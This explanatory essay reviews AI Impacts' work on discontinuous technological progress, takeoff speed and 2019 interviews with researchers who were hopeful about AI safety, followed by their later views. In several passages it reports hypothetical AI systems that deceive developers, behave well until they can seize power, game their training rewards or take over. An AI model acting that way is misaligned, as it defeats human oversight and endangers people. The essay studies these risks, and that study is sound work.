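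Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had a discontinuity at one of those changes. For example, the highest temperature at which a material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the jump of 1987. Grace had checked this pattern only quickly. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect continued fast progress.

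The group looked at two trends in AI and found no jump of ten years in either. AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the modern boom in neural networks, was a few years ahead of the trend in labelling images, but that trend covered only two years. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a point about four years ahead of the trend stands out.

### How common jumps really are

About 32% of the trends contained a large, robust jump. People had suggested these cases because they looked abrupt, so the figure doesn't measure the chance that an ordinary technology has such a jump. AI Impacts calls it a loose upper bound on that chance. The bound is loose partly because the staff examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

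At the end of 2018, Larks, who wrote an annual review of AI safety organisations for donors, asked how many cases the group had investigated and found *not* to be discontinuous. In the 2020 results, 18 of the 38 trends had no jump of ten years or more, and 26 had none that was both large and robust. About fifty suggestions were still unexamined or unfinished, often for lack of data, so the results for the full list are unknown.

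Nuño Sempere had already written *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent study of a few trends prompted by the group's list of research ideas. He later tried a broader and fairer sample, 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind, but used a cruder test. After reading briefly about each technology, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity and that 12 of these, or 24% of the sample, were big. AI Impacts had examined eight of the same technologies and found discontinuities in only three, while Sempere had rated seven as plausibly big discontinuities. If closer study confirmed about three in seven of his big cases, the rate would fall to around 10%, close to Sempere's own estimate for large, robust jumps. The samples overlap so little that the true figure could easily be twice that or half.

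The question for AI is whether a jump will happen around one particular level of ability, and even a good rate for technologies in general would not settle it. Grace reported that large, robust jumps occurred in about 0.1% of years in the average trend but made up about 14% of total progress. For example, if a trend rises by one unit a year for 86 years and then by 14 units in the next, only one year in 87 has a jump, but 14% of the progress happens in that year. The 14% seems more relevant to human-level AI, which is a level of ability rather than a date. It too comes from trends that people picked for looking abrupt, so the chance for AI should be lower unless AI is special.

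### Economic growth and a smooth takeoff

AI Impacts also used economic history to study takeoff. In a 2019 page on historical growth, it found that the world economy's growth rate had risen enormously over the long run, and that naively extending this pattern would imply massive further increases within a century. But over the past fifty years or so, growth had fallen far behind the pattern.

Growth that keeps speeding up in this way follows a hyperbola, as the size of the warships did. If an economy takes 1,000 years to double, then 500, then 250, and so on, all of its later doublings fit into a finite time. The economy could then transform within a few years while staying on its long-run curve. In February 2018, Christiano had defined a fast takeoff as world output doubling in one year before it has ever doubled in four, and he later put the chance of one at about 30%. The historical record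 makes large accelerations more believable, but estimates of ancient output are crude, and output is best measured for the past half-century.

### The measure applied to 2026

The same calculation can be applied to the recent acceleration in AI. Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the data for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster.

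At the new pace, the loss falls by 0.13 in ten months, which would have taken 5.9 years at the old pace. Subtracting the ten months that passed puts progress about five years ahead of the old trend, half of what AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. The improvement was also spread over several models, so no single model produced all of it.

Five years may still be too high. In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then several delayed improvements arrived together. If so, part of the excess is catching up after a stall, which AI Impacts does not count. On the other hand, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Epoch AI's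 *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures of what finished models can do and found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

At the new pace, the excess would reach ten years in late 2027, after about 20 months. Even then, AI Impacts might not record a discontinuity, because its staff usually treat a lasting increase in speed as a new trend from the third data point on.

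## Interviews with researchers who expected AI to go well

AI Impacts also interviewed a few researchers at length, which gave them more room to explain their views than a 12-minute survey allows. In 2015 and 2016 the questions were mostly about what was still missing for human-level AI, and in 2019 they were about why some people expected advanced AI to turn out well.

*Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI* (Grace, 2016) contains notes from a 2015 conversation that Grace and Salvatier had with Bach, an AI researcher. They were designing their survey at about that time, and also asked him how to improve AI forecasts. Bach thought that people still had to understand how minds represent things and how the parts of a mind fit together. He guessed that this would take between 12 and 200 ideas on the scale of backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors.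 At one such idea a year, that would take 12 to 200 years.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Tom Griffiths*, which Adamson conducted in 2016, Griffiths listed hard problems on which AI researchers might learn from human minds, such as forming goals, guessing other people's intentions and learning from very little data. He answered the common objection that jets don't work like birds by saying that both have to deal with aerodynamics, and he hoped to find the equivalent for intelligence. He also said that humans are already autonomous agents who could destroy all human life but mostly behave safely, so it may be worth studying how we produce "human-compatible humans".

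### Five hopeful people

In August and September 2019, Bergal, Long and colleagues asked five people whether it was valuable to put significant effort into reducing the risk from advanced AI. Three worked on AI safety: Christiano, then at OpenAI, and Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, PhD students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The others were Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Christiano had co-founded AI Impacts, and Gleave had recently directed lottery money to it.

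The interviewers were looking for arguments that AI is "safe by default", meaning that it will probably be made safe without extra effort by people who are worried about it now. Safety would still take work, but on this view ordinary developers will do it because they want systems that behave as intended.

**Christiano** estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10% and that a concerted effort could halve this loss, according to Rohin Shah's newsletter summary of four of the interviews. Expected value is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a 10% chance of losing everything and a 20% chance of losing half both count as a 10% loss.

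As Christiano saw it, the argument for expecting disaster is that developers can't tell a well-meaning system from one that behaves well only until it can seize power, and can't define "doing the right thing" precisely enough to select for it. He found this plausible but thought any one of several possibilities would be enough to avoid disaster. The problem might not exist, a little effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build the dangerous systems.

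He also argued that very few things can be as bad as a 10% loss. If ten independent dangers each took a tenth of the future's value, 35% would be left, but fifty would leave only 0.5%. Anyone who thinks the future is worth a lot should therefore doubt that a particular danger is that large. Readers of the newsletter objected that this argument is about where most of the value lies, not how likely disaster is. For someone falling from a 90-storey building, most of the expected value lies in the cases where there happens to be a net, but that doesn't make a net likely. The objection seems right, though it doesn't affect the ways out.

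*Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal 2019) lists Christiano's disagreements with MIRI, whose researchers were much more pessimistic. Christiano didn't think the lack of solutions so far was much evidence that the problem was hard, because many theoretical problems turn out to be either solvable or provably impossible. Bergal's post gives the time needed as 100 years, whereas the newsletter gives ten. The difference matters because a solution that takes a century is no use if human-level AI arrives in twenty years. Christiano also asked for less than MIRI for later generations of AI. He wanted to leave the next generation of intelligent systems in at least as good a position as humans had been in, without guaranteeing that every later generation would be safe. But he wanted safe systems that could compete with unsafe ones, whereas MIRI was aiming only for a narrow system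 that was safe.

**Shah** put the chance that things would go well without additional safety work at about 90%. He was considering only AI systems that pursue goals other than ours, according to a note in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), so his figure leaves out, for example, a future in which AI serves only a few groups of people. He later told readers that at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%, but probably not 70% or 99%.

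His main reason was that AI would improve gradually, so faults would appear while they were still survivable and researchers would correct them. If an AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70%, though he was much less confident in this figure. The two figures imply that he gave such a jump at most a one in seven chance, because a one in seven chance of a jump with a 70% risk of doom would already account for the entire 10%.

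Shah also expected more capable systems to be easier to understand, because they would use concepts similar to ours. For example, researchers might find a neuron that responds when one person in a dialogue is deceiving another. One colleague replied that the concept of deception would be useful even to an honest system, so finding it in the network wouldn't reveal whether the system meant to deceive anyone. Shah's last reason for optimism was that trained networks looked to him more like bundles of habits that tend to earn reward than like the systems in the usual arguments for AI risk, which have a fixed objective and a separate intelligence serving it. He said this mostly made him doubt those arguments and was not itself an argument for safety.

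**Gleave** thought there was a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as MIRI believed, and a 20–30% chance that developers would solve it by default. He thought safety work was worth doing because it might change the outcome in the remaining 60–70% of cases. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, he also gave a 60–70% chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm without such work. That estimate is consistent with his optimism, because predicting a significant risk of harm is a much weaker claim than predicting harm, let alone extinction.

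He doubted the step from "superintelligent AI" to "everyone dies", because the AI would have to outsmart all of humanity working against it and would start without property or legal protection. But he thought that AI researchers had become almost obsessed with flashy results at the expense of reliable engineering, and that they still had no good way to give a system information about what people want. He thought a few people could do a lot of good by getting the rest of the field to pay attention.

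**Robin Hanson** thought it was too early to work on AI risk. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he compared such work to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have known almost nothing useful, he argued, and would have done better to save the resources for later.

Much of Hanson's case depended on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big steps. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it comes from a single discovery, the chance is about one in 200 every year, including next year, and someone should probably prepare. If it needs thousands of small advances, it will take close to 200 years and there will be plenty of warning. Hanson thought the second was more likely, because the most-cited papers get only a small share of all citations in every academic field, even mathematics,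 and the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. He accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it was no larger than others in the past 70 years of computing.

He put human-level AI at least a century away. AI researchers usually say 40 or 50 years, but he distrusted that estimate, partly because they name much later dates when asked about jobs. The group's survey found the same framing effect. He preferred to ask experienced researchers how far their own area had come in 20 years. He also worried that if thousands of fans predict doom too early, the public will have stopped listening by the time there is a real problem.

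Hanson's advice to wait is sound only if his forecast of when human-level AI will arrive is right. He said that people should build up a field just before they need it. If human-level AI was twenty or thirty years away in 2019, that was about the right time to start building the field.

**Davis** gave the lowest figure. Long (2019), in *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks*, quotes him as putting the chance that autonomous AI will be one of our major problems within two hundred years at "less than one in a hundred". He was much more worried about people misusing AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), he argued that intelligence doesn't bring unlimited power, since Neolithic villagers could kill a genius from 2019. He thought it was not very hard to build an AI that people can switch off, unless someone malicious designs it or it runs something like the power grid.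 He also thought an AI with common sense would see that there is no point in turning the world into paperclips.

Long mentioned a reply to Davis's earlier writing. In the reply, a time traveller gains great power in the past by knowing things that nobody there knows. In the original version, the traveller could also take modern technology along. Davis said he had missed or forgotten the reply, and the conversation soon turned to ethics. Larks, the reviewer of AI safety organisations, complained that the speakers had found the main disagreement, how much power superior intelligence gives, and then moved on. The transcript supports the complaint. Davis's exception for the power grid also deserved a follow-up question, because companies have good commercial reasons to put AI in charge of things that are expensive to switch off.

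### Whether current methods would be enough

Some of these views depended on what kind of AI people would build. Shah's last reason, that AI would be a bundle of habits without a separate objective, assumed something like the methods of the time. He thought there was about a 30% chance that small variations on those methods, with far more computing power and data, would produce human-level AI. Gleave put the chance at 10–20%, because systems still had poor memory, needed enormous amounts of data and struggled to apply what they had learned to new tasks.

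Long and Bergal's 2019 page of arguments against current methods is mostly a list of such gaps. Many of its items came from Gary Marcus, Davis's co-author on a book published that year. Such a list shows what AI can't yet do, but it is weak evidence of a method's limits, since more computing and data may fill the gaps. Davis thought AI needed a major change of direction to acquire common sense. He said he would be impressed by a program that could read a simple story, or watch a film, and answer questions about it. Systems based on deep learning now do this routinely, so this task didn't require the change of direction.

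### The shared argument and its weak points

Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, described what the optimists had in common. They argued, roughly, that AI will improve gradually, that its problems will show up early, and that ordinary AI researchers will then fix them.

All five seemed to expect progress without a sudden jump, which fits the group's finding that large jumps are uncommon. MIRI's researchers disagreed. Even if they were wrong, gradual progress could still be too fast to react to. Shah stressed that by gradual he didn't necessarily mean slow. Gleave thought a sudden jump extremely unlikely, but still found it plausible that the world economy would double in six months before it had ever doubled in 24 months. At that speed, institutions that take years to pass a law would have little time to learn from mistakes.

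Shah thought problems would show up early, because any AI capable of causing extinction would have to deceive people, and it would be very surprising if nobody had caught an earlier, weaker system doing so. Bergal raised the common worry that developers would misread the early failures and then release a bigger system that deceived them successfully. Shah admitted that he had no particular argument why this couldn't happen. Developers could also catch a system hiding information and still not know whether it did so on purpose.

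The claim that researchers will fix the problems got the most criticism. Bergal had the impression that MIRI expected developers to patch the visible fault and release the system again. When AI Impacts posted the summary on the forum LessWrong, one reader wrote that ordinary programmers don't stop and fix things, and asked what would make AI developers more cautious. A commenter on the newsletter wrote that machine learning has a strong culture of trying random fixes until something seems to work.

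Shah gave the example of fairness. Researchers noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly and did a great deal of work on the problem. Companies meanwhile kept using the systems, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example shows that researchers respond to problems, but not that they will hold back a product until they have solved them. Shah expected more care where extinction was at stake, since it would be as bad for the developers as for everyone else. Developers have this reason to take care only if they believe in the danger, and according to his newsletter, Shah would worry more if people still disagreed about it when powerful AI arrived.

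Bergal's instinct was to defer to safety researchers, but she had reservations because much of what they told her was not technical. She thought economists or sociologists might be better able to judge whether companies fix faults when it costs them money, and she suggested studying recent cases in which people in technology had fixed faults at a cost. Shah and Christiano also said that learning how institutions had handled similar problems could change their minds.

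### A small and selected group

AI Impacts chose these people because they were hopeful, so their agreement isn't evidence of how common such hope was. Another LessWrong reader asked whether the group would also interview pessimists. The AI Impacts wiki lists conversations only with the five. Without interviews with pessimists, readers had to learn MIRI's position from the optimists, several of whom said they didn't understand it well. Hanson complained that people worried about AI rarely engaged with their long-standing critics, but his interview prompted a long reply, *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview*, which disagreed with almost all of it.

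It is also unclear how unusual the optimists were. In her post on Shah, Bergal called his 90% "unusually large". A commenter pointed out that a 10% chance of catastrophe is reason enough to work on AI safety, and asked for evidence that other safety researchers put the chance higher. Bergal replied that this was her impression from conversations, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area. Shah thought he was optimistic for an alignment researcher but perhaps pessimistic compared with the public.

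### What they have said since

In late 2021, Shah got some of the debate he had wanted when he and Yudkowsky argued at length, as part of a series of published discussions with MIRI. He also joined the technical safety team at Google DeepMind, as 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* describes. Hanson remained unworried about a sudden takeoff. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* reports that Hanson put the chance of one ending the world below 1%. In 2019 he had given no such figure, saying only that other people's estimates were too high.

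In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano said that failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which was close to his estimate in 2019.

By November 2026 Christiano sounded much more worried. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of this in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his three-year estimate as near 50% if AI labs fail to take proactive steps.

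These are chances of an event within a few years, whereas the earlier figures were losses of value over the whole future. A 50% chance of takeover would match a 10% loss only if takeover destroyed about a fifth of the future's value. Christiano called it "a terrible situation" in which many people would quite likely die, so he has probably become much more worried, though the figures don't show by how much.

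In 2019 he had said that he might change his mind if more powerful systems turned out to be deceptive. In the lectures, he worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He still expected fixes for this to help for the next few generations of models, but he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also warned that if China stole a lab's most advanced system, the lab might be unable to slow down even if it saw its models go wrong in time to fix them.
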